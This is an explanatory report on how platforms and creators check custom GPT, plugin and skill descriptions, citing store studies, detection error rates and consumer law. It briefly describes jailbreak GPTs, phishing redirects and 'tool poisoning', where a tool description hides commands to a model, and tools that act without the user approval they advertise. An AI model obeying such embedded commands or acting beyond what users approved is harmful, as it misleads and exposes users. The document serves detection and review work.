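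For a GPT made in-house, the administrator can read the specification and look for fields that take free text, such as "query", "message" or "original_text". Someone with editing access can then press the "Test" button beside each action to see what data it sends and receives. Including an invented name and medical condition in the test message will show whether either reaches the server. For an outside GPT, the administrator can ask the creator for the specification and reject the GPT if they won't supply it. Any connection rebuilt for a plugin needs the same checks before staff use it.

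## How a platform can review listings

An administrator who wants to check a public GPT depends on what its creator is willing to show. OpenAI hosts the description, instructions, files and action specifications of every GPT in its store, so it could compare them without asking the creator.

### The rule on accurate descriptions

Under OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, creators promise that everything they publish about a GPT, including its description, is "at all times, complete, accurate, and not misleading". "At all times" covers the charity that deletes its handbook and forgets to edit the description. A description of a sentence or two can't be complete, so OpenAI presumably doesn't read that word literally.

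This rule is separate from OpenAI's usage policies, which list what people may not do with its products. The January 2024 version of those policies had a similar rule against misrepresenting a GPT's purpose (Bai, 2024, *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*), and creators who broke it risked a warning, limits on sharing or exclusion from the store. In October 2025 OpenAI moved to a single set of policies for all its products. The current *Usage policies*, in force since 20 November 2026, have no general rule about descriptions, but they ban deceit, impersonation, and stating or implying that an AI holds professional credentials.

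The description "Your personal housing lawyer" would probably break the rule on credentials even if the assistant never gave a wrong answer. For an assistant limited to England, the description "Help for tenants across the UK" would break only the accuracy clause in the terms, unless the creator meant to deceive people. A tenant would find the second description harder to complain about, because users can report GPTs that violate the usage policies, but the terms don't mention a way to report a description that is simply wrong.

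### What OpenAI checks

OpenAI asks for a creator profile and privacy policy links, and it may automatically check a GPT against its sharing and policy requirements before the GPT goes public. When the store opened in January 2024, OpenAI announced a review process with human and automated parts. Its current page on publishing mentions only the automated check.

OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes automated tools that look for problematic content in GPTs and a trained team that helps assess user reports. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, staff may also review content that the software has flagged. Penalties can include warnings, account limits, and restrictions on access to a GPT or its place in the store. Neither page mentions comparing a GPT's description with its instructions, though OpenAI may do so without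 announcing it.

A creator whose GPT fails a check can edit it and try again, keep it private, or appeal where that option is available. OpenAI's *Appealing a GPT restricted from sharing* explains that the creator can't edit or share the GPT while an appeal is under way. Someone who thinks a flag is half right therefore has to choose between fixing the GPT and contesting the decision. The outcome arrives by email. (The page has the same text for a denied appeal as for an approved one, which looks like an editing mistake.)

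### Forbidden GPTs and misdescribed GPTs

Most of these checks look for forbidden GPTs. A GPT can be forbidden and accurately described, or allowed and badly misdescribed.

| | Allowed | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate description | A recipe assistant that gives recipes | An essay tool that offers to help students cheat, and does |
| Misleading description | The charity's assistant after someone deletes the handbook | A "trading assistant" that leads users to a phishing site |

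Early press complaints were mainly about GPTs that openly advertised a forbidden purpose. *GPT Store Shows Lax Moderation* summarises TechCrunch's March 2024 survey of the store. Humanizer Pro, then ranked second in the Writing category, offered to make AI-written text undetectable. Other GPTs offered to get around ChatGPT's safeguards or let users chat with trademarked characters. Some presented themselves as Elon Musk or Apple, often without a notice that they were unaffiliated, which could mislead users as well as break the rules. The OECD's *OpenAI's GPT Store Flooded with Copyright-Infringing and Policy-Violating Chatbots* (2024) classed the matter as an incident rather than a hazard, meaning that harm had already happened.

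That September, Gizmodo's *Porn Generators, Cheating Tools, and 'Expert' Medical Advice* reported more than 100 apparent violations. BypassGPT, which helped students evade AI detectors, had been used over 50,000 times and appeared on the store's front page. Gizmodo also found misleading claims of expertise. AI Immigration Lawyer was presented as "a highly knowledgeable AI immigration lawyer", and one GPT had "your go-to expert" in its description despite having "(not legal advice)" in its name.

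A policy change can also make a forbidden GPT acceptable without anyone editing it. The store's January 2024 rules banned GPTs dedicated to romantic companionship, but the current usage policies don't list them. The description of a GPT called "AI Girlfriend" is as accurate now as it was under the old rules.

### Three ways to review a GPT

| Review | Catches | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the listing | Forbidden purposes stated openly; claims to be a doctor or lawyer | Anything the creator leaves out | One short model call, or a few minutes of a person's time |
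| Comparing the listing with the configuration | Missing files, unstated limits, hidden commercial ties, undisclosed actions | False claims that appear in both texts; instructions that the model ignores | A longer model call, and access that only the platform has for every GPT |
| Testing behaviour | What the assistant does in practice | Anything that the prompts don't trigger or the reply doesn't show | Several chats per GPT, and a judgment on each reply |

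*GPTRACKER*, by Shen, Shen and colleagues, is the largest study based on reading listings. Every two weeks from March to October 2024, their software searched the store for 10,000 common English words, collecting 755,297 GPTs in total. They used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to score each GPT for forbidden purposes such as fraud, malware and hate speech, based on its name, description and conversation starters. Two researchers then read the listings of the 3,166 GPTs that met a cut-off of 0.7 and agreed that 2,051 of the GPTs were misused, which is 65% of those flagged and under 0.3% of the collection.

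Shen and colleagues counted a GPT as misused only if its own listing revealed a forbidden purpose. Their method therefore mostly found GPTs whose listings were open about what they were for, and it can't estimate how many GPTs have misleading descriptions. Some of the GPTs were less capable of serving their forbidden purpose than their listings suggested. The researchers clicked the conversation starters of 1,314 misused GPTs and recorded 4,579 conversations. The study's figure of 28,464 "flows" counts the separate messages inside those conversations, including ones between the model and its tools. GPTs that used no tools answered 84% of the malware prompts but only 46% of the hate-speech prompts.

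To find creators who hid their purpose, the researchers scanned the websites linked to the GPTs. They found 50 domains that at least four security companies rated as malicious, or that redirected to such a site. These domains appeared on 446 GPTs by 50 creators. One creator made 21 GPTs for people interested in topics such as quantum computing and cryptocurrency, with descriptions that mentioned free registration and a bonus. Arrows in the text pointed up to the creator's link, which passed the scan but redirected visitors to a phishing site. Domain verification did not keep these links out of the store, because it confirms only who owns a site.

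Domain scans also produce many false leads. Hou and colleagues counted a domain as suspect if any security company had marked it. They found 677 such domains, whose owners had made 4,264 apps. Their separate scan for malicious intent flagged only 106 of those apps (2.5%). A single warning about a creator's website is a good reason to look at the GPT more closely, but not to remove it.

Of the three reviews, comparing the listing with the configuration is the most promising for catching misleading descriptions. Software without AI can find a description that mentions a handbook when the GPT has no files, a name that refers to a retired model, or an action that the description doesn't mention. It can also search the instructions for phrases like "do not mention" and pass the results to a person. A language model could then check claims that need interpretation, such as "across the UK".

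The platform has to ask that model a narrow question, because a general consistency score like the one Hou and colleagues used would flag far too many GPTs for a team to investigate. It could ask whether the instructions contain a fact that would make some users choose another assistant. It would still need a separate check for false credentials that appear in both the description and the instructions. OpenAI's terms already license it to test and modify any GPT that a creator shares, including those two texts.

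### Testing at scale, and the base model's share

Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Chatbots*, automated a behaviour test for policy violations. They searched the store for words such as "girlfriend", "hacking" and "homework", and completed tests on 782 of the 821 GPTs they found. For each GPT, GPT-4o read the title and description and wrote five direct requests that might lead to a violation. It then judged the replies against a more detailed version of OpenAI's policy, and a GPT failed if it committed a single violation.

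By that standard, 459 GPTs (58.7%) failed: 98% of the romantic ones, about two thirds of the academic ones and 7.4% of the cybersecurity ones. The overall rate depends heavily on how many of each kind the search returned, so it doesn't apply to the store as a whole. The romantic GPTs also failed under the companionship ban, which OpenAI has since removed from its usage policies.

The judge's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.975 on the replies that the researchers checked. But they checked only 40 replies, labelled by one person, and 39 correct out of 40 is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 87%. If the judge wrongly failed 2.5% of acceptable replies, and its errors were independent, about 12% of fully compliant GPTs would fail over five replies. The judge probably did better than that on cybersecurity, where only 7.4% of GPTs failed for any reason.

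The main study tested only plain requests. The researchers had also written prompts that used role-play or fiction, but they left these out because the three people labelling the replies agreed with each other little more than chance would predict. Wording affected the replies even to plain requests. One cybersecurity GPT refused to help build a monitoring tool when the prompt mentioned that the target hadn't consented, but helped when the prompt didn't mention consent.

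Rodriguez and colleagues then repeated 688 of the 782 sets of prompts in ordinary ChatGPT running GPT-4. The custom GPTs had failed on 382 of these sets (55.5%). GPT-4 failed on 348 of the same 382 (91%) and on 14 that the custom GPTs had passed, for an overall failure rate of 52.6%. Most of the violations therefore came from the underlying model. The clearest exceptions were romantic GPTs that took on a partner's persona or inserted links to similar chatbots elsewhere, which GPT-4 did not do when given comparable prompts.

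Removing a GPT for writing an essay that ordinary ChatGPT would also write achieves very little. Shen and colleagues suggest comparing suspicious GPTs with the original model to find the ones that behave worse. That comparison is right for deciding whether a creator built something harmful, but a GPT that passes it can still have a misleading description. If a tutor's listing promises that it never does homework and it does, the promise is false even if the behaviour came from the original model. To find such cases, a platform would have to base its prompts on the claims in each description, as in the housing test, rather than on the policy.

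Cost is no longer much of an obstacle to automated testing. Rodriguez and colleagues spent $10.06 writing prompts and judging replies for all 782 GPTs, a little over a cent each, not counting the cost of running the GPTs. They estimated that a five-minute human review would cost about $1.25 in UK wages. At those prices, testing all the GPTs that Shen and colleagues collected would cost just under $10,000, and having people review them would cost over $940,000. Outsiders are also limited by how many prompts an account can send. At the 40 prompts every three hours that Shen and colleagues were allowed on a paid account, one account would take more than six years to send each of those GPTs a single message.

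### Why approval at publication isn't enough

Suppose the housing assistant passes every check on Monday, and on Tuesday its creator adds the line about recommending only Larkfield Law and presses Update. Monday's approval doesn't cover the new configuration. OpenAI's page on publishing describes a check before a GPT becomes more widely available but doesn't mention another when the creator updates it. There may well be one, but creators and users can't tell from the page.

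Other changes don't go through the editor. The owner of an action's server can start keeping postcodes that the server used to discard. A harmless link can start redirecting visitors to a phishing site, and OpenAI can replace the model.

Shen and colleagues found that people frequently updated both misused and ordinary GPTs after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o and new tools, even though they were creating fewer new ones. Personal accounts can no longer publish new GPTs, so a check that ran only at publication would examine very few GPTs.

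A platform could keep a record of the configuration that passed review and repeat the comparison whenever the description, instructions, files or actions change. It could also rescan links on a schedule and rerun behaviour tests when it retires a model. Reviewing a random sample of unedited GPTs would show how much the other checks miss.

Human reviewers could start with the most-used GPTs. In the GPTracker collection, 89% of ordinary GPTs had 100 conversations or fewer, which leaves about 80,000 with more than that. Reviewing each of these for five minutes would cost around $100,000. New phishing GPTs would mostly be among the little-used ones, so the cheap automated checks should still cover every GPT.

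### What happened to the GPTs that people reported

Over five months in 2024, Hou and colleagues saw 5,462 apps disappear from the six stores they followed, and judged that 132 of them were probably removed for policy violations, including a GPT that had given medical advice. Creators can delete their own apps or make them private, so the total is poor evidence of how strictly the stores enforce their rules.

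Reports from researchers had a clearer effect. Shen and colleagues sent OpenAI a list of 1,804 misused GPTs on 11 September 2024, and 1,316 of them (73%) were gone by 25 September, the largest wave of removals in their data. Many of the GPTs had been in the store for months, so it seems OpenAI could act quickly once it had the list.

Rodriguez and colleagues had less success. OpenAI answered their email after five days and asked them to report each GPT through a public form, which wasn't practical for so many. Over the next two weeks, seven of the GPTs disappeared. The kind of violation may partly explain the difference. After Gizmodo sent its list, the porn generators, deepfake tools and betting advisers disappeared from the store, but many of the cheating tools and medical advisers remained, and OpenAI kept promoting some of them on the home page.

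The home page is the easiest part of the store to review. Shen and colleagues found about 200 GPTs there, which one person could check in 17 hours at five minutes each. But a harmful GPT can get a prominent place. PC Gamer's *OpenAI removes incredibly grim, previously recommended chatbot suggesting invasive surgeries to men* describes one that OpenAI had featured in the Lifestyle category. The GPT rated a user's photo as "subhuman" and recommended surgery costing tens of thousands of dollars.

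### How many flags would be right

Nobody has published error rates for a detector of misleading GPT descriptions, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose a store has 100,000 listings, and 2% of them (2,000) are seriously misleading. The detector has 90% sensitivity, so it flags 1,800 of those and misses 200. It has 95% specificity, so it also flags 5% of the 98,000 acceptable listings, which is 4,900. Of the 6,700 flagged listings, 1,800 (27%) are seriously misleading.

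| Share of listings that mislead | Specificity | Flags | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95% | 6,700 | 1,800 (27%) |
| 2% | 99% | 2,780 | 1,800 (65%) |
| 10% | 95% | 13,500 | 9,000 (67%) |
| 0.3% | 95% | 5,255 | 270 (5%) |

The detector is still useful in the first row, because checking the 6,700 listings it flags at five minutes each takes about 560 hours, compared with more than 8,300 hours for the whole store. The detector would be a bad basis for automatic penalties, since nearly three quarters of the creators it flagged would have done nothing seriously wrong.

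A stricter cut-off reduces false alarms, but it can miss most of the real cases. On the sample that Shen and colleagues used to choose their cut-off, raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 improved precision from 74% to 81% but reduced the share of misused GPTs that the software caught from 83% to 21%.

Adding a second, different test usually works better. Suppose the platform runs a behaviour test with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity on the 6,700 flagged listings. The test would still flag 1,440 of the misleading listings and 245 of the acceptable ones, so 85% of the remaining flags would be correct. Together, the two tests would miss 560 of the original 2,000 misleading listings. This assumes that the two tests' errors are independent. If role-play causes errors in both, more false alarms will remain.

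### What to do with a flag

Most mismatches are probably mistakes, so a platform should usually first ask the creator for a correction. It can quote the two conflicting lines, "across the UK" and "Cover England only", and set a deadline. The creator may know that the description is right and the instructions are out of date. If the platform blocks the GPT without explanation, the creator won't know what to fix. In *GPT not included in GPT Store*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a creator with more than 30 GPTs found that ChatGPT no longer allowed some of them in the store and blocked all sharing of others. Another participant wondered whether OpenAI was excluding creators outside the United States.

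Some creators won't reply, and others have moved to a plan that doesn't let them edit. In either case, the platform could rewrite the description itself, which OpenAI's licence appears to allow. The safest edit is to delete a phrase that the configuration contradicts. Adding a fact is riskier, because it may reveal instructions that the creator had good reason to keep private, and the platform would be responsible for any error in the new text. If a model rewrites the whole description, the result may be accurate only because it is vague.

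Labels are a better way to add facts. "Sends data to an outside service", "No files attached" and "Edited since last review" can come straight from the configuration, and they remain true even if the flag was wrong. A "Reviewed" label is more dangerous because users may think someone has checked the advice.

A platform can move a listing down the search results while it waits for an answer. This protects new users without taking the assistant away from people who already rely on it, but it doesn't protect anyone who arrives by a direct link. The creator may never notice the change, so the platform should tell them about it.

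Removal makes sense for phishing, for a hidden financial interest, or for a claimed medical or legal qualification that the creator refuses to remove. OpenAI's terms allow it to remove any GPT at any time without notice, but it should still tell the people who used the GPT why it did so. Otherwise, a tenant in Glasgow who followed advice based on English law may never learn that the advice was wrong.

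Removing a GPT also doesn't stop its creator from publishing a similar one. Shen and colleagues found five creators who did this, and they suggest tracking creators' records to catch repeat offenders. One of the five had published "Vortex GPT [JAILBROKEN]", which disappeared from the store around the end of July 2024. On 3 August the same creator published "Vortex GPT", leaving out the only word in the name that had indicated its purpose.

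## Descriptions of plugins and skills, which the model also reads

A person picks a custom GPT from the store, and ChatGPT does not use its description in the conversation that follows. ChatGPT can pick plugins and skills itself. According to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*, it automatically uses an installed plugin that is relevant to the user's request, although users can also call one by name with an @ mention. The model judges relevance partly from descriptions, so a bad description can now lead to a bad answer even if no person has read it.

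### From a request to a loaded skill

A plugin can contain skills, connected apps or both. A skill is a folder that contains a file called SKILL.md. Agent Skills' *Specification*, which defines the format, requires a name field of up to 64 characters and a description field of up to 1,024 at the top of that file. The description should cover what the skill does and when to use it. The skill's instructions follow these fields.

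Suppose the housing charity has turned its assistant into a skill. The description reads "Answers questions about renting in England from our handbook. Use when someone asks about deposits, repairs, rent increases or eviction."

1. At startup, the assistant loads the name and description of every installed skill, at about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) per skill. Anthropic puts them in Claude's system prompt, the text that the model receives before the user's first message.
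2. A tenant writes, "My landlord won't give my deposit back." The model compares this with the descriptions and finds one that mentions deposits.
3. The assistant loads the rest of SKILL.md, which should be under 5,000 tokens.
4. If the task calls for it, the assistant opens the handbook or another file in the folder.

The assistant saves space by loading only the skills' names and descriptions at first. For fifty skills, these take about 5,000 tokens, but loading all their instructions could take 250,000. The model therefore chooses a skill without having seen its instructions, much as a visitor to the GPT Store chooses a GPT.

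The specification gives "Helps with PDFs" as a poor description. Its good example lists the operations, such as filling in forms and merging files, and the kinds of request that should trigger the skill. If the charity's description were only "Helps tenants", the model might not connect it with a question about mould in a bedroom. It would then answer from its general training, without loading the charity's rule about asking where the tenant lives. "Expert help with any legal problem" is too broad, and could load the skill in a conversation about unfair dismissal, which the handbook doesn't cover.

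When the model wrongly chooses a skill, it still reads the skill's instructions. If the description says the skill covers the whole UK and a tenant in Glasgow asks a question, the model will find "Cover England only" in the instructions and can tell the tenant. When the model wrongly passes over a skill, it never reads the instructions that could have corrected its answer, and the tenant may not notice because the answer will be just as fluent.

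An inflated plugin description can affect far more conversations than an inflated description in the GPT Store, which misled only people who opened that GPT. Once someone has installed a plugin, an overly broad description can lead the model to use it in conversations on other subjects. If the plugin connects to an outside service, that service may receive data from those conversations.

### How much the wording matters

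The best evidence on how models choose tools is about tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside software. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools, each with a name, a description and a list of inputs. Plugins can include MCP servers, which do roughly what actions did for custom GPTs.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, treat selection as a choice of the most probable tool. In simplified notation, the model picks the tool t that maximises

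P(t | the user's request; t's name, description and inputs)

The formula doesn't include the tool's code because the model can't see it. If a description is too vague, every tool can score below the threshold for use, so the model picks none. Another tool with a broad enough description can also score higher than the right one.

The researchers altered descriptions and measured how often models chose each tool. Clearly stating what the tool was for had the largest effect on selection (11.6%), followed by accuracy (8.8%). When several servers did the same job, models chose the one whose description met the researchers' standard 72% of the time, against a baseline of 20%. Since the servers were equivalent, the difference came from the wording. A well-written description could presumably also lead a model to choose an inferior tool, because the model can't check the description against the code.

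Many developers give models little information about their tools. Of the 10,831 servers in the study, 73% had repeated tool names and 3,449 gave the wrong meaning for an input.

Selection also gets harder as the number of skills grows. *SkillSeek* (2026), a study of how agents search for skills, cites an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 completed 51.2% of tasks with hand-picked skills, but 40.1% when it had to find skills in a pool of 34,000. Poor descriptions may not explain all of the drop, since the search can fail in other ways.

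One possible remedy is to search the full instructions as well as the descriptions, but the evidence is mixed. An earlier study found that the instructions were decisive for ranking the right skill first. In *SkillSeek*'s own test, adding them to the search index lowered the agent's success rate by 3.2%. Both results could be right, because an agent can find the expected skill and still fail to finish the task.

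### Rules for text that steers a model

OpenAI's terms already require accurate descriptions of custom GPTs. The guidelines in OpenAI's *Plugins* add rules for text that a model uses to make choices. A tool's description must match its behaviour, must not recommend "overly broad triggering" beyond the user's intent and the plugin's purpose, and must not favour or disparage other plugins. OpenAI may reject a plugin if a tool's description leaves its behaviour unclear.

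These rules are necessary because a description can contain commands to the model as well as information about the tool. Security researchers call putting malicious commands in a description "tool poisoning". A poisoned description can still match the tool's code, so comparing the two won't reliably reveal the commands. A platform has to check separately for text meant to control the model.

Plugins add another way for a description to go out of date. According to OpenAI's *Submit plugins*, changes to a published plugin's MCP server go live once they pass automated checks, but the developer must upload a new package to change the plugin's description or skills. If the charity removed its office lookup from the server, the public description would still advertise it until the charity uploaded a new package. Tool descriptions are less prone to this problem because they come from the server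 and can change along with the code.

### What survives the move from a custom GPT

OpenAI is encouraging creators to move their GPTs to plugins before custom GPTs retire. Visla, a video software company, and Pickaxe have summarised OpenAI's migration plan. The table draws on their summaries, OpenAI's help pages and the SKILL.md format.

| Part of the custom GPT | In the plugin |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Become a skill |
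| Knowledge files | Become reference files |
| Connected apps | Can move across, but users may have to authorise them |
| Custom actions | Don't transfer; the creator has to rebuild them |
| Recommended model | Has no field of its own in SKILL.md |
| Sharing | Needs setting up again; new workspace plugins start private |
| Description | Needs checking by the creator |

OpenAI refers to migrating a GPT's "published instructions and knowledge", so a creator with unpublished edits should press Update first. The same page doesn't mention the old description, so creators shouldn't assume that it will carry over or improve. A copied store description will often explain what the assistant does but not when to use it, because the person opening the GPT had already decided to use it. A model may write the new description. According to OpenAI's *Skills in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT uses a built-in skill called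 skill-creator when someone asks it to create or change a skill. The result needs the same checks as a description from GPT Builder.

The creator can test the new description with ten requests that should trigger the skill and ten that are just outside its purpose. Each request should go in a new chat without an @ mention, since naming the plugin skips the choice being tested. The test should ideally include other plugins that the intended users are likely to have. The description "Helps tenants" might work when only one housing skill is installed and fail when a second one has a more specific description.

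A public GPT doesn't automatically become a public plugin. Colleagues have to install the new version, and adding a plugin to a workspace's directory doesn't add it to the public one. To list it publicly, the developer has to verify an identity and submit the plugin for review. OpenAI also expects plugins to do something its products can't already do. If reviewers apply that rule strictly, they will reject many assistants that add only a few instructions to the standard model.

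Google has announced a similar change for Gems, its counterpart to custom GPTs. Skills will replace Gems no sooner than 1 March 2027 for business customers and 1 June 2027 for education, according to Comms With AI. Google and Microsoft both build their skills on the SKILL.md format, so the advice about descriptions applies to their skills too.

### How often the descriptions are wrong

In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared tool descriptions with code on 2,214 servers written in Python. They found 19,200 tools, of which 2,170 had no description. For each of the other 17,030, their software collected the tool's code, including functions up to three calls away, and a Claude model compared it with the description.

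The software asked the model twice, once whether the texts were consistent and once whether they were inconsistent. If the answers conflicted, a third prompt decided. The wording greatly affected the results on 400 tools that people had also judged, 197 of which had real mismatches.

| Question to the model | Mismatches found, of 197 | False alarms, of 203 |
|---|---|---|
| "Are they consistent?" | 93 | 4 |
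| "Are they inconsistent?" | 197 | 53 |
| Both, with a third prompt to settle disagreements | 192 | 8 |

A study that used only one of these questions could have reported a rate far too low or somewhat too high. This is another reason to be cautious about the 2024 GPT Store figures, which came from a single prompt to a much weaker model.

The combined method flagged mismatches in 1,907 tools, or 11.2% of those with descriptions. Human reviewers found that 4% of the flagged tools had no mismatch and that 2.5% of the unflagged tools did have one. Across the whole collection, that would mean about 75 false alarms and 380 missed mismatches, so the true rate is probably a little higher, at about 13%.

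The same correction reduces the share of mismatches the software catches from the published 97% to about 83%. The test sample had equal numbers of flagged and passed tools, but in the full collection the passed tools outnumbered the flagged ones by eight to one, so even a low miss rate among the passed tools leaves many mismatches undetected.

The most common problem, in 35% of the cases, was a description of functions the code didn't have. About a quarter of the cases involved undisclosed side effects. One tool was described as converting PDFs "locally" but uploaded them to an outside service. Another was described as getting the user's approval before submitting an order to an exchange but submitted it without asking.

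Mistakes also clustered, with 183 servers (about 8% of the total) accounting for 60% of the mismatches. Finding one wrong description on a server is therefore a good reason to check the others before using that server.

Meng and colleagues also found more unsupported claims than undisclosed functions in skills. Of the 442 inconsistencies they found, 218 were unsupported claims and 183 were direct conflicts. Since the study covered claims anywhere in a package, many of these inconsistencies would not have affected whether a model chose the skill.

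Their system, SkillConsist, extracts declared and actual behaviours from a package and searches for a counterpart to each. It reports that something is missing only if it has finished searching the relevant parts. When the researchers removed that requirement, false alarms rose from 278 to 5,039. DeepSeek-V4 Pro, a general-purpose model, was tested without this structure. When it had to identify the specific inconsistencies in the ClawHub skills, only about one in eight of its reports was right. People who ask a chatbot to compare a skill's description with its contents should look up every line it cites.

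These comparisons can also help find malicious skills. An existing screening method caught 42 of the 84 malicious packages in a test set of 133. Adding the medium- and high-risk inconsistencies found by SkillConsist raised that to 53, with one more false alarm. The packages came from a collection built to test attacks, so the gain may differ in a public registry.

Skill files also have flaws other than mismatches. Hong (2026), in *From Anatomy to Smells*, reports that over 99% of SKILL.md files broke at least one guideline for good writing, which is too many for the result to help anyone choose between skills. The more useful finding is that these flaws rarely disappeared as the skills changed, so a later version number is weak evidence that somebody has fixed the text.

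### Which findings from the GPT Store still apply

People can often read a skill's instructions, which is the biggest improvement over public GPTs. A skill from a public registry or a colleague arrives as a file, and OpenAI advises reading it before uploading it to ChatGPT. Anyone with the file can check whether the instructions do what the description says and whether the description covers what the instructions do. For public GPTs, this usually required extracting hidden text. Plugins are less open than skills. Users can review a plugin's description, skills and apps before installing it, but the code on its MCP server can be as hidden as the server code behind a GPT's action.

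Access to the text doesn't guarantee that anyone will correct it. The most popular ClawHub skills were public, and about half still had inconsistencies.

The percentages from the GPT Store don't apply to plugins and skills, because the studies measured different things. The lower figure for tools (11%, against 30% for custom GPTs) doesn't show that developers write more honest descriptions than GPT creators.

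The advice on testing behaviour also applies to plugins and skills, with the selection test added. The control is easier to run because a tester can ask the same question with the plugin disabled. False credentials remain a problem.

Lists of search terms made GPT descriptions in the store look like spam, but Agent Skills recommends including specific keywords in a skill's description because they help the model recognise a relevant task. They help only if the skill's instructions cover those subjects.

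The charity now has to write for people deciding whether to install the skill and for the model that selects it. One description can serve both: "Answers questions about renting in England from our 2026 handbook and drafts letters to landlords. Use for deposits, repairs, rent increases or eviction notices. Do not use for Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland, or for court forms. Sends the user's postcode to a partner law firm." That is under 300 characters, less than a third of the format's limit.

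## What creators and platforms must disclose, and what more they could

Creators and platforms that offer AI assistants are subject to general rules against misleading consumers, most of them much older than the assistants, and to a few newer laws about AI that appears to be a licensed professional. Neither US federal law nor EU law has a standard form for describing an assistant.

### The American test for deception

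The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law in the United States, can act against deceptive business practices. Its policy statement on deception (FTC, 1983) is still the usual summary of its test. The FTC considers whether a claim, omission or practice is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, even if it has not misled anyone yet. If the seller is addressing a particular group, such as people with a terminal illness, the standard is a reasonable member of that group. The claim, omission or practice must also be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people choose or do. This requirement is very close to the test suggested earlier for omissions from a description.

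Suppose an American version of the housing assistant covers only Ohio, and its creator is choosing between two descriptions: "Your friendly guide to renting" and "Your personal housing lawyer for all 50 states."

The generic description would probably pass. The FTC doesn't usually pursue subjective words like "friendly", or exaggeration that ordinary people don't take seriously. The description leaves out the Ohio limit, but the FTC notes that not every omission is deceptive, even if the missing information would help consumers. An omission is deceptive when it makes something else misleading, such as a claim or a reasonable expectation. A tenant in Texas could argue that "guide to renting" implied the whole United States. That argument would be much stronger if the assistant had answered with Ohio law instead of turning the tenant away, and stronger still if it steered tenants to the law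 firm that made it. A description can therefore be lawful even if it tells users nothing useful, but vagueness doesn't protect a creator who is hiding something that matters.

The second description has a clear legal problem because "all 50 states" is false, and the FTC presumes that express claims are material. "Personal housing lawyer" is less clearly false, since few tenants would expect a human to answer. But they might reasonably expect the software to do what a lawyer does, and when a claim has two reasonable meanings, the seller is liable if either is false.

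A disclaimer might not correct a misleading store description. The FTC says accurate small print may not correct a false headline, because people may read only the headline. Telling the user about a limit in the assistant's first reply may also be too late, since a deceptive first contact can break the law even if the customer later learns the truth.

The FTC is more cautious about acting against sellers of cheap products that people buy often and can easily judge, because those sellers want repeat business. A free assistant is cheap, but tenants can't easily judge the legal advice it gives, so this is a weak reason for not acting against its creator.

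### DoNotPay, the "robot lawyer"

The closest real case to an inflated GPT description is DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to "the world's first robot lawyer". In a complaint announced in September 2024, the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer, and had not hired or retained lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. Commissioner Ferguson pointed out in a separate statement that DoNotPay's website featured praise it attributed to the Los Angeles Times. The praise came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a blog the newspaper hosted for young people.

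DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and no court ruled on them. Under the final order of January 2025, it had to pay $193,000 and tell people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the settlement.

Creators can learn more from the order's conditions than from the payment. The FTC's *Decision and Order* bars DoNotPay from claiming that its service works like a human lawyer, or does any professional's job as a professional would, unless it already has competent and reliable evidence. This evidence must be tests or studies that qualified people have carried out objectively, using methods the profession accepts. The order's definition of professional services includes medicine, psychology, accounting and teaching. DoNotPay must also keep any test results that contradict a claim for five years after it last makes that claim.

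Much of this case was about missing evidence. By that reasoning, the creator of an "expert" assistant can't defend the word by pointing out that nobody has found a wrong answer. The 20-question test described earlier, with a housing adviser marking the replies, would provide some evidence, but so few questions and a single marker probably wouldn't meet the order's standard.

The order binds only DoNotPay, and the FTC seems unlikely to pursue a hobbyist whose free GPT has had 50 conversations. Larkfield Law, the invented firm whose assistant recommends it to tenants, looks much more like DoNotPay because it makes money from people who believe the description.

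### AI that implies a health licence

California has had a more specific rule for health since 1 January 2026, when the state legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) took effect. California already restricted the titles that unlicensed people could use, and AB 489 lets licensing boards enforce those restrictions against anyone who "develops or deploys" an AI system that uses such a title. It also bans wording that implies a licensed human is giving the advice. Each use of a banned term is a separate violation.

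The law covers both the "advertising" and the "functionality" of a system. A store description is presumably advertising, and what the assistant says in a chat is functionality, so a creator can't avoid the law by writing a modest description for an assistant that introduces itself as a psychologist. Matching the description to the instructions doesn't exempt the creator either.

Medical GPT, the "friendly virtual doctor" from the 2024 store, shows how the two clauses differ. "Doctor" may well be a restricted title, but "virtual" makes it harder to argue that the description implies a human doctor. Legal+, "Your personal AI lawyer", falls outside AB 489 because the law covers only health professions.

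The California Board of Psychology mentions reviewing websites, advertising and chatbots in its *Legislative Advisory*, and lists cease-and-desist letters, citations and formal discipline as possible penalties. One passage applies the rule to "any person, business, or organization", and another to people and entities that the board regulates. The first would cover an unlicensed hobbyist, but the second might not. No enforcement action under AB 489 appears to be public so far.

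California's legislature tried to go further in 2026 with Senate Bill 903, which would have banned advertising chatbots as therapy (Ibarra, *As AI 'therapists' dish out advice*, 2026), but the governor vetoed it (The Professions Cloud, *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)*, 2026). An assistant that offers "CBT support" without using a professional title or implying a human therapist therefore probably doesn't break AB 489. If the assistant never uses CBT, like the two GPTs that researchers tested in 2024, the general rule against deception is a better basis for a complaint.

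### European rules

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 works much like the FTC's test. A business breaks it by giving false or deceptive information, or by leaving out information the average consumer needs, if this is likely to lead that consumer to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. In its guidance, the European Commission interprets "decision" to include continuing to use a free service. The directive covers traders, so it would apply to Larkfield Law but generally not to someone who made a GPT as a hobby.

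Under the Digital Services Act, a platform that hosts other people's material isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, but it must give people a way to report such content and act promptly once it knows. If an assistant store counts as a hosting service, it could lose this protection by failing to act on a precise report that a description is false. A report that quotes the description and a reply that contradicts it is therefore more useful than a low rating.

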